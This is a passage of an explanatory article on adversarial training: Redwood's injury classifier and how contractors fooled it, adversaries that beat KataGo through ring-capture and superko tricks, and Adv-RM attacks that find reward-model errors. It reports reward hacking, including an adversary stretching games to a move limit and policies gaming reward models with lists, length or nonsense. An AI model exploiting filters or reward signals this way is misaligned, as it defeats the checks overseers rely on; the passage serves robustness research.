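Because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, the people who judged the test data could not answer "unsure", so many borderline rewrites counted as successful attacks. Attackers relied more on ambiguity against the more hardened classifiers, so the time needed to find a clear injury may have risen by more than the measured times did.

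The preprint and the conference version differ on how much the tool helped. The preprint reports a tenfold speed-up, based on one contractor who found a failure every 20 minutes with the tool and one in three and a half hours without it. The conference version's later experiment, with more contractors, found a speed-up of about 1.5 times against the baseline and 1.7 times against the final classifier. The share of random snippets rejected also changed, from about 30% in the preprint to about 25%. The preprint's abstract led with the drop in injurious sentences to 0.003%, which the baseline had achieved without adversarial training. The conference abstract gives the attack times instead.

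The team also tested every classifier on the rewrites that contractors had made to attack the others. The final classifier blocked most attacks aimed at earlier classifiers, while attacks that worked on it worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. Its remaining weaknesses therefore seem to have been there from the start rather than introduced by retraining.

Successful attacks also became somewhat milder. One researcher rated ten successful snippets per classifier for how blatant the injury was, without knowing which classifier each had beaten, and the average tended to fall as training progressed. The most blatant snippet that beat the baseline revealed that a character had only one hand left, while the most blatant one that beat the final classifier implied that a character's father had died some time before. This is weak evidence because one person rated only ten snippets per classifier,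 and the attackers' habits may explain the trend just as well as the classifier's strength does.

### The retraction

In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published in September 2022 under his username, Ziegler (dmz, 2022) regretted that the tone of Redwood's first announcement had been too positive and had given a misleading impression of what the project had achieved. The team also added a notice to the original post. The team had hoped for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injurious sentence, but random sampling still turned up failures, adversarial training had not made them rarer, and blatant failures remained.

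A colleague found one of these examples in about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool. In its last sentence, a man snaps out advice about patrol vehicles and watercraft, then his eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, well below the threshold. The paper's appendix includes a similar example, in which the man's heart explodes, and reports that it took about an hour to find. The contractors' average of 26 minutes is therefore a poor guide to what a person with different habits could find.

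In a follow-up test, the team ran the classifier on tool-assisted rewrites it had not been trained on. With a cut-off of 0.5, it classed more than 99% of them as harmless, although labellers had marked most such rewrites in the training data as injurious (79% in the post and 62% in the paper, though the higher figure may include "unsure" answers). But at the strict threshold of 0.002, the paper's appendix reports very few misses on the same kind of data. Training had raised the scores of these snippets enough to get them rejected, but the classifier still rated nearly all of them as more likely harmless than not.

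The improvement was real for use as a filter, which only needs to reject injurious text. But it depended heavily on a threshold that also rejects a quarter of harmless sentences, and a classifier that identified injury more accurately would not have needed such a strict threshold. According to the post, the project does not prove that adversarial training fails, because poor choices in the training process could also explain the results.

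### Why the classifier remained breakable

Ziegler partly blamed the training examples. Contractors had instructions to lower the classifier's score as much as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, so they worked at the edge of the definition of injury. In one randomly chosen rewrite, the only sign of an injury is a text message about snow, which the characters had agreed to use as a code. Disagreement among the people labeling the test sets supports his explanation, since they disagreed on 0.4% of ordinary snippets and 10.2% of adversarial ones. The training data held few disguised examples of blatant injuries, so the classifier unsurprisingly kept missing them. It is unclear whether it would have learned from such examples, because nobody collected enough to find out and it had already failed to fit the examples it did have. Including the hand-written examples three to five times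 as often in training had almost no effect.

The team had also retrained the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted rewrites. Many contractors found a simple trick and used it repeatedly, and frequent retraining would have forced them to look for others. The collection records offer some support for this, as the time per example rose from 13 minutes to 22 after the single update. The share of submissions that labellers judged clearly injurious also rose during the collection, from 40% to 70%, though part of that improvement may be due to feedback and practice.

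Ziegler suspected that the classifier had learned to recognize the contractors' style and score it as more likely to be injurious, which would make it safer against those contractors and hardly anyone else. The lack of improvement on random stories and the researcher's quick success both fit this explanation. The 0.5 test fits less well. A classifier that recognized the style perfectly and learned nothing else should have given such a snippet a score close to the share of rewrites that were injurious, which was above one half. Nearly all the scores were below that, so the classifier can have recognized the style only partially.

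The explanation with the widest implications is that the task itself depends on comprehension. A classifier that doesn't understand that a sentence implies an injury will let it through even if, in Ziegler's terms, it is "trying its best". Larger models would make fewer such mistakes, but that wouldn't teach researchers much about alignment, where the worry is that a system could do harm because it is capable. The test snippets that the classifier missed fit this explanation, because they imply injury through hints that a person might also overlook.

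The exploding-eyes example does not fit that explanation. "Died instantly" states the death outright, and a classifier that caught all but two of 2,447 ordinary injuries had almost certainly learned to count death as an injury. It seems more likely that the odd words around the death lowered the score, much as altered pixels change the output of an image classifier.

Model size probably limited what the classifier could learn from the attacks. Ziegler thought the models were too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples, roughly the number that people wrote in the first and third rounds. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), from the research organization FAR.AI, makes this plausible, reporting clear gains from size among adversarially trained models but little among models fine-tuned only on clean data. A larger classifier might have gained more from the same attacks,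 though a larger baseline would not necessarily have been much harder to break. The conference paper had predicted that bigger models would perform substantially better but leave researchers in much the same position, since even the best models of the time misunderstood things that people find obvious.

For a future version, dmz proposed counting only vividly described injuries as failures and training the generator to avoid them. A weak generator would then almost never fail, since it would rarely write a vivid injury by chance, and one skilled enough to write such scenes should also be able to learn not to. The 2022 data cannot be used to test this idea because the team never trained its generator that way. Redwood chose not to rebuild the project almost from scratch and turned to simpler tasks where a program could check for failures, with no wait for contractors.

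## KataGo: retraining a superhuman Go program against its exploits

Redwood's researchers could partly explain their classifier's failures by its small size and by disagreement over what counted as an injury. Testing adversarial training on the board game Go avoids both problems. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, and the rules of the game determine who won without human labels. From 2022 to 2024, researchers attacked KataGo, and both they and its developer, David Wu, retrained it in response. Each round of retraining stopped the attacks that had prompted it, but each time a newly trained attacker beat the program again.

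### The game and the evaluator inside the program

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

KataGo's neural network has two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Monte Carlo tree search explores possible continuations one position at a time, running the network on each new position and spending more effort on lines that look promising. Each step of this search is a "visit", so the number of visits per move measures how deeply the program searches. The value head is the learned evaluator, and search can correct its errors only by looking far enough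 ahead to reach positions that the value head evaluates correctly.

KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its policy head learns to imitate the moves that search selects, and its value head learns to predict the winner. Self-play resembles adversarial training because the opponent improves along with the player. Idealized versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

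### The attack

Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023, first version 2022) that KataGo's actual training had not converged to such a strategy. They trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. The adversary's network had about one million parameters, compared with 47 million for the KataGo network it attacked.

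The adversary played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than copy it. During search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An adversary that always loses learns slowly, so training started against old, weak versions of KataGo without search. As its win rate rose, the adversary faced later versions, and then opponents using more search visits per move.

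The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Under the scoring rules in use, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones, even doomed ones, so KataGo was ending games while behind on points. Wang and colleagues added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing when doing so could still affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games, and the team trained another against the patched program.

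This adversary exploited a much deeper weakness. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary version at 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary gets KataGo to surround a small group of the adversary's stones with a closed ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it, which decides the game. A human player in KataGo's position would capture the small group first, since it has few empty points next to it and cannot escape. For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

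The adversary loses even to amateurs, which Wang and colleagues regard as evidence that it exploits a specific blind spot in KataGo. Years of use by enthusiasts and professionals had apparently not exposed that blind spot. The adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but the adversary had not trained against either program, and its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of theirs.

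People could use the trick more effectively. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without any computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and he even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt among the other programs that cyclic attacks can beat. ("Cyclic" refers to the ring.)

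### KataGo's official adversarial training

In December 2022 Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The value head learned from the results of these games. Wu wrote the first positions by hand, based on the adversary's games. He later added others that Go players had found online, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

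Starting self-play games from custom positions was an established way of repairing KataGo's weak spots. About 14% of its self-play games start from custom positions that ordinary self-play rarely reaches, including ones from a notoriously difficult corner opening called the Flying Dagger. A small share of cyclic positions was meant to improve KataGo's handling of them without weakening its normal play.

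The retraining worked well against the original adversary. By May 2023 KataGo beat it in 94.1% of 2,000 games without any search, according to *Early adversarial training*, another page from the project, and at 32 visits it won all 50 test games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the retrained networks, which took the equivalent of about 1,155 days of work by a single Nvidia V100 graphics processor. After that, the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 games at 100,000. It still captured a ring, but on the side of the board instead of in the corner.

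Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. A few channels in the network's 26th layer responded very differently to the two positions, while earlier layers showed no such pattern. Adversarial training affected those channels in a similar way to breaking the ring. The retrained KataGo had therefore learned something about cycles, but not enough to recognize a danger that a human beginner can learn to avoid.

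Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), a team that included several of the original attackers, ran a larger follow-up in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They tested a KataGo network from December 2023 that had received over three times as much adversarial training as the May version. After another round of training, their cyclic adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, and the researchers suspected that Wu's retraining had left the adversary fewer options.

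In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack and from a new one described below to KataGo's training data. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained an adversary against the May network for only 293 GPU-days, starting from the adversary that had beaten KataGo a year earlier. The new adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring, won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

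The weakness to the larger ring predates the latest retraining. The same adversary also beat the December network in 35% of games at 65,536 visits. The adversary trained specifically against that network had missed the weakness and won less often.

### The gift attack

The other new attack uses no ring. Tseng and colleagues started from an early version of the original adversary, which had not yet discovered cyclic attacks, and trained it against the December 2023 network. They hoped this starting point would lead it to explore more widely. The resulting attack won 91% of games against the network playing at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which the network is already superhuman.

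KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two of its stones. Normally KataGo could then capture one stone back, but here that would recreate an earlier board position, which the superko rule forbids because repetition could make a game go on forever. One of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life, and KataGo loses the game. A human player would just protect the two stones. The mistake is odd because the network's input directly marks the moves that superko forbids, and the sacrifice would gain KataGo nothing even without the rule.

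More search weakens the gift attack much more than it weakens the cyclic attacks. The gift attack's win rate falls steeply above about 1,024 visits, and Pelrine could reproduce it against KataGo at one visit but not at 256 or 512 visits. He and his colleagues point out that the loss follows the gift within a small, fixed number of moves, so a slightly longer search finds it. In a cyclic attack, the ring may be captured almost any number of moves after the decisive mistake, so the value head's error can persist beyond the moves that the search covers.

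The adversary also learned a form of reward hacking during training. It prolonged games with repeated captures until they reached a limit of about 900 moves. The program scored these unfinished games as they stood, so the adversary could have won some that it would have lost if play had continued. At one point 59% of its games reached the limit. Counting them as losses reduced the share to 22%, and giving them a lower reward than the worst ordinary defeat reduced it to zero.

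### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method relied on people choosing positions, and it changed only a small share of the training games. Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive version that needed no hand-picked positions. They started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary, and ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo on 82% self-play games and 18% games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary. When KataGo's results stopped improving, they trained the adversary against the hardened program.

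Over the nine rounds, retraining KataGo took 282 GPU-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In every round, KataGo learned to beat that round's adversary in more than 95% of games when using 256 search visits per move. It also kept its resistance to earlier adversaries, probably because their games stayed in its training data. But it rarely won every game, even though each adversary was a weak player in general, and it remained vulnerable when it used only about four visits per move.

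The ninth adversary, which KataGo never trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All nine adversaries attacked rings, which varied in size, location, and the shape of the group inside. A person who could beat one adversary could almost certainly beat them all, but KataGo's defence did not carry over smoothly from one variant to the next.

A real-world attacker would not have had access to the intermediate versions of the program, so the researchers trained two more adversaries against only the final version. One started from the early, pre-cyclic stage of the original adversary and used less than 5% of the computing power used to train the hardened program and the adversaries along the way. It won 81% of games at 512 visits. Its attack still involved a ring, held together by pairs of stones that normally form a very secure connection. When the adversary threatened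 to separate one pair, KataGo connected the stones and lost the whole ring, although it could have captured one of several exposed enemy stones instead. The other adversary started from the finished cyclic one and won 91% at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits, the two won only 4% and 5%.

An adversary's failure does not necessarily mean that KataGo has become more robust. In the middle rounds, the fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did poorly against the versions of KataGo they faced, but the ninth beat every earlier version, even at high visit counts. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the weak adversaries had probably got stuck during training, and that KataGo had not been any harder to beat in those rounds.

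Adversarial training made KataGo slightly weaker. At 4,096 visits, the final version was about 107 Elo points weaker than the original network, which won about two-thirds of the games between them. Both were still far stronger than any human.

### A different kind of network

All the vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, which process a board by combining information from neighbouring points, layer by layer. Wu had suggested that such networks might learn a local method for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that this method fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly, and trained the program through self-play without adversarial training.

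After 563 GPU-days of training, the new program played at about the level of the best humans when it searched 32,768 positions per move. It won two of three games against professionals. It lost the third largely because of the Flying Dagger opening. KataGo was trained on special positions for that opening, but the new program was not.

The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against this transformer at 512 visits, despite never having played one before. After another 409 GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program with a cyclic attack, which he found the easiest of his successful attacks to carry out. Because the adversary's training built on the original adversary's, its total compute was over four times the transformer's, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much compute an attack on a transformer would take from scratch. It does show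 that the weakness is not specific to convolutional networks.

The error also appears on small boards, where seeing the whole position should be easier. In one position on an 11×11 board, Black was winning, but the transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning at 512 visits. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate correctly fell to 1.7%. With more search, the program also judged the original position correctly. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a more likely cause than the architecture, though they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would avoid the problem. A program that plays only against itself may never lose a game by misjudging a ring, because its opponent tends to make the same mistake.

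### Why the repairs failed against new attacks

Retraining teaches KataGo about the positions it sees, and a single adversary produces a narrow set of them, so a fixed attack takes little compute to stop. In the first of the nine rounds, KataGo's win rate against the adversary levelled off after 14 GPU-days. A new adversary then looks for a variant against which the earlier training fails. If KataGo had learned the general idea that a surrounded ring can be captured, changing the shape would not have helped the adversary. Wu's positions and the nine adversaries supplied many examples of that idea, but KataGo did not learn it in a form that covered all the variants.

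These results make it less likely that a more capable model alone would have solved Redwood's problem. KataGo played ordinary Go better than any person but learned less from thousands of cyclic games than an amateur can learn from an explanation. It became strong by training for average performance in self-play, which did little to teach it about rings.

Tseng and colleagues define a measure of what the repairs achieved. For a program $\pi$ with a fixed amount of search per move, its training-compute robustness at level $p$ is

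$$R_p(\pi)=\min_{t\in T}\big\{\,c(t)\;:\;\Pr[\pi_t \text{ beats } \pi]\ge 1-p\,\big\},$$

where $T$ is a set of ways to train an adversary, $c(t)$ is the computing cost of method $t$, and $\pi_t$ is the adversary it produces, which may search no more than $\pi$ does. In practice nobody can try every method, so an experiment gives only an upper bound, the cost of the cheapest successful attack found so far. At the 50% level the bound can never exceed the cost of training $\pi$ itself, because an equally strong program wins half the games.

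The table gives the compute used to train each cyclic adversary, in GPU-days. "Added" training covers only the final stage, and the total also includes training the earlier adversaries that each one was built on.

| Program attacked | Added training | Total training | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at greater depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 2,223 | 2,223 | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
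| KataGo, May 2023 | 1,155 | 3,378 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 1,098 | 4,476 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 293 | 3,671 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds, ninth adversary | 1,005 | 7,337 | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds, new adversary from an early stage | 1,237 | 1,401 | 4% | not reported |
| After nine rounds, new adversary from the original | 211 | 2,434 | 5% | not reported |

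Tseng and colleagues report an improvement, in that attacks on the retrained programs took more total computing power and won less often at high visit counts. The gain from Wu's official training looks fragile. The compute used to train KataGo almost doubled between the 2022 network and the May 2024 one, but the successful adversary's total compute was about 10% of KataGo's for the 2022 network and 9% for the May 2024 one. Someone who already had the May 2023 adversary needed only 293 more GPU-days to beat the newest network. Luck may explain part of this, since the researchers suspect that the December adversary had settled on a narrow shape that was hard to improve.

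Newly trained adversaries almost never beat the nine-round program at 4,096 visits, but the ninth adversary won 59% of its games at that depth, so winning attacks did exist. Adversary training is also hard to predict. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visit counts, and the two new adversaries might have done the same with more training.

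KataGo adapted faster to later attacks, which is one sign of real learning. After Wu added positions from the December adversary, that adversary's win rate dropped sooner than the original adversary's had in 2022 and 2023, when the decline took several hundred million training steps. Retraining may therefore require less training as the collection of known attacks grows, even if it doesn't prevent the next one.

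Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually close the gap, but in their experiment finding attacks used up the computing budget. They suggest searches that need less computing, including the relaxed adversarial training that Christiano and Hubinger proposed, and training methods that generalize better from a few attacks. Another option is to train the program against a varied population of opponents instead of a copy of itself. They had not tried these on KataGo.

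### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The May 2024 network was the last that Tseng and colleagues attacked. A larger type of KataGo network appeared that month, but attacking it would have required changes to their software. No one seems to have published an attack on KataGo's newer networks since, so it is unknown whether they resist a freshly trained adversary.

Volunteers had contributed more than 95 million training games to KataGo as of July 2026, according to its official training site. A new 28-block network came out in March 2026, trained mostly on the project's public data with a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters). A much larger 40-block network followed in April, and the project began using it to generate self-play games. The site's announcements cover strength, speed and larger boards but do not mention cyclic positions, so it is unclear how much adversarial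 training the new networks have had.

People still rely on KataGo's judgement. KaTrain, a program for playing and analysing Go, included a new version of the KataGo engine in its August 2026 release. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo's estimates of who will control each point to measure the tension in a position. In the paper's tests, this measure changed little whether KataGo searched 20, 50, 100 or 200 positions per move. The tests used games that KataGo had played against itself. Before 2022, games of this kind had left KataGo's misjudgement of rings uncorrected.

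## Adv-RM: reward models trained against a policy that hunts their errors

No fixed rule identifies a good chatbot answer the way the rules of Go identify a win, so developers who want to train a reward model on its own errors need another way to recognize them. Having people check every suspicious answer is slow and expensive. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) proposes using a second reward model instead. Its method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. The method then adds these answers to the first model's training data as examples of bad ones.

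### Overoptimization and the earlier remedy

Bukharin and colleagues wanted to reduce the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues had measured, in which a policy's score keeps rising while its answers get worse. Under reinforcement learning, true quality followed a slightly different curve from the one for best-of-*n* sampling:

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $d$ again measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and quality peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Developers often penalize KL divergence to keep the policy close to where it began. In these experiments the penalty worked like stopping training early, because quality at any given distance was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

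Another remedy is an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores developers combine. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ in three ways:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad R_{\min}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{var}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\big(R_i-R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2 .$$

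If one model scores an answer far too high, the mean still rises. The minimum is unaffected as long as another model scores the answer accurately, and the third formula subtracts a penalty that grows with the disagreement between models.

Coste and colleagues reused Gao's gold-standard design and also flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. With best-of-*n* up to 12,500 answers, quality never declined under the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did decline under the mean when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty only reduced the decline, and eliminating it also required a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

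Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*. Working at Google with human preference data, they built 25 reward models for each task by pretraining five language models from scratch and fine-tuning each one five times. The 25 models did about equally well on ordinary test data but scored an optimized policy's answers differently. Models that shared a pretraining run tended to overrate the same answers, so ensembles drawn from different pretraining runs worked better. In one summarization test, answers chosen with such an ensemble beat the original policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from a single pretraining run and 85.3% for a single model.

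Even the more varied ensembles shared errors. Policies trained on chatbot preferences wrote about half their answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward model was trained on summary preferences. When it was trained to check factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers, which leaves less to get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles capture uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it for inputs far from their training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

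### How Adv-RM finds bad answers

An ensemble uses disagreement among its reward models to restrain the policy during training. Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement is a good sign of a bad answer only when it is extreme. In a synthetic test with a gold model, the correlation between disagreement and true quality was only −0.05 among answers from an ordinary language model, but −0.70 among answers written to provoke disagreement. Adv-RM uses disagreement only to find extreme cases for retraining.

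Let $R_1$ be the score from the reward model under attack and $R_2$ the score from the second model, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacking policy could simply look for answers on which the two scores differ most, provided that $R_1$ is high. But it might then find good answers that both models like and merely score differently. To avoid this, Bukharin and colleagues gave $R_2$ a much larger weight. The attacking policy's reward for writing answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

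$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x),\\[2pt] R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives to an ordinary model's answers to the same prompt. The team tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$. The constant $C$ makes any answer below the threshold unattractive, and its size is 25. (The appendix lists it as −25, which works only if the constant is added.)

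Suppose $\lambda$ is 10. An answer with $R_1=2$ and $R_2=-3$ gives the attacking policy a reward of 32. If both models score the answer highly, say with $R_1=2$ and $R_2=1.5$, the reward is −13. If the target gives the answer a low score, say $R_1=-0.5$, the reward is −25.5. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the policy towards answers that the target overrates and the second model scores very low.

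The attacking policy starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chatbot model from Meta. Adv-RM collects the answers it writes during training and keeps those that satisfy

$$R_1(x,y)>T(x)\quad\text{and}\quad z\big(R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y)\big)>1.96 .$$

Here $z$ is how many standard deviations the difference is above its average for ordinary answers. If those differences followed a bell curve, about one ordinary answer in 40 would pass the second condition.

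Each answer that passes becomes the rejected half of a preference pair. The preferred half is an ordinary answer to the same prompt that the target scores above average, and no person looks at either. The reward model then trains on these pairs with the usual loss,

$$L=\log\!\big(1+e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}}-r_{\text{preferred}}}\big).$$

The loss is 2.13 when the rejected answer leads by 2 points and 0.13 when it trails by 2. Adversarial pairs start with the rejected answer ahead, so each one changes the model more than a typical pair the model already ranks correctly.

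The developers add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch. They then train another attacking policy against the new model and repeat the process. They stopped after two rounds, when the attack no longer worked. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policies worse, perhaps because the attacking policy's answers were too similar. Redwood's contractors had also tended to reuse tricks that worked.

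### How often the attacks worked

Bukharin and colleagues first tested the attack in a synthetic setting, where they could check its results against a gold reward model. This model, Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, relabelled a public preference dataset. The target and the second model were 8-billion-parameter models trained on those labels, and they differed only in the order of their training data. An attack counted as a strict success if the target scored the answer above average while the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average.

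On 128 test prompts, every Adv-RM attack met the strict standard. TextFooler, an older method that swaps words for synonyms, never met it, and neither did rewriting answers in other styles, such as Shakespearean English. Training a policy on the target reward model's score for three times the best number of steps succeeded 1.3% of the time, because the answers often had quirks such as heavy formatting without being much worse.

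On the training prompts, the full method had a strict success rate of 92.9%. The rate fell to 73.3% without the filter and to 16.4% with equal weights on the two models. Without the threshold it was zero, presumably because the policy could then earn reward by writing answers that both models disliked.

The team also attacked three reward models that had topped RewardBench, a standard test of how often reward models pick the better of two answers. Four people judged 50 pairs of answers per method without knowing which method had produced them. Two large language models also judged the pairs, with the answers shown in both orders. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each judge confirmed.

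| Reward model attacked | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge | Best earlier method, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The paper's introduction claims success rates above 80%, which is roughly right for the human judges but not for all the others. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the language-model judges underestimate the attack because it may fool them too. These judges can also overestimate an attack. TextFooler's success rate against the Skywork model was 56% when judged by DeepSeek-R1 but 20% when judged by people.

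Each reward model had its own weakness. The Skywork model could give a high score to an answer that only repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model sometimes rewarded long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter one sometimes rewarded text without punctuation. Accuracy on a benchmark had not ruled out these errors, which most readers would spot at once.

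### What the hardened reward model gained

The team hardened reward models with 8 billion parameters rather than retraining those three large models, and used the hardened models to train chatbots of the same size. With real preference data, a policy trained on a hardened model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained on an ordinary reward model, which gave its best results after about 80 steps. In the synthetic setting, the best gold score any policy reached rose only slightly, and the main gain was that the score held up when training continued.

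Adversarial training hardly changed the reward model's ordinary accuracy. Its overall RewardBench score rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, with a gain on difficult chat questions (61.2% to 64.0%) and a drop on ordinary ones (97.2% to 96.1%). These differences are small, and the team had used RewardBench to choose which saved version of each model to keep.

Comparing Adv-RM with a simpler method, RRM, makes it clearer where the gain came from. RRM also adds pairs to the training data, but its bad examples are answers to other prompts, which take no extra work to produce. Bukharin and colleagues call RRM a strong baseline, although training with Adv-RM was more stable. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training the reward model on any clearly unsuitable answers, and the rest from training it on answers chosen to exploit it. The two methods can be combined.

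Training the attacking policy accounts for most of Adv-RM's extra computing. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model took 32 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s, and training a chatbot against it took 192. Each round of Adv-RM added 192 GPU-hours for the attacking policy and 32 for the new reward model, so two rounds raised the total from 224 to 672.

DeepSeek-R1, Llama 405B and the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model judged the real-data policies. The Nemotron model had just proved vulnerable to the same kind of attack. No humans judged the policies, so the results would not show a fault that all three models missed. The synthetic experiment has the same limit, because it defines true quality by the Nemotron model's preferences.

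### Errors that both models share

Adv-RM relies on $R_2$ to label an answer as bad. If both models overrate an answer, the large weight on $R_2$ makes the attacking policy's reward strongly negative, so training steers the policy away from that answer. Training therefore discourages the policy from finding the errors that defeat ensembles, and Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM may miss bad answers that all the reward models rate highly. Hardening removes the errors that only the target makes, so a larger proportion of the remaining errors will be ones both models make, and the next policy can exploit them.

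How much this matters depends on how different the two models are. In the synthetic experiment, they shared a base model and data and differed only in the order of the data, which is less variety than Eisenstein and colleagues found they needed. When the targets were the Skywork and 340-billion-parameter models, the second model was the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron, a more independent check. But that Nemotron could also reward nonsense in the middle of a long answer, so Adv-RM would have missed errors of that kind in a target. The team also reports that attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other. That is weak evidence that their errors differ, because when the larger model was the target, the attacking policy was rewarded for answers that scored badly on the smaller one.

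Later studies suggest that such overlap is common. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language-model judges err on the same preference pairs. For $n$ judges with average error correlation $\bar\rho$, the equivalent number of independent judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

The errors of ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which made the group equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading commercial models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three erred on the same pair 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula, two such judges would be equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. These errors were on ordinary test pairs, and the overlap could be larger or smaller on answers that a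 policy has optimized.

Choosing a second model from another developer might help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or a base architecture, and also when they are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, judges from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models from Google. Pairs of one leading model and one small open model had a correlation of only 0.07.

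A weaker second model would share fewer of the target's errors, but it would make more of its own. With a weight of about 10, an answer can earn a large reward mainly because $R_2$ scores it very low, even if $R_2$ is wrong. The answer then enters the training data as a bad example, and the target learns the second model's mistake. This was probably rare in the synthetic experiments, where the gold model confirmed nearly all the attacks. For the 340-billion-parameter model, people judged only about four-fifths of the supposedly bad answers to be worse than the answers they were paired with. Some of the rest may have been about as good.

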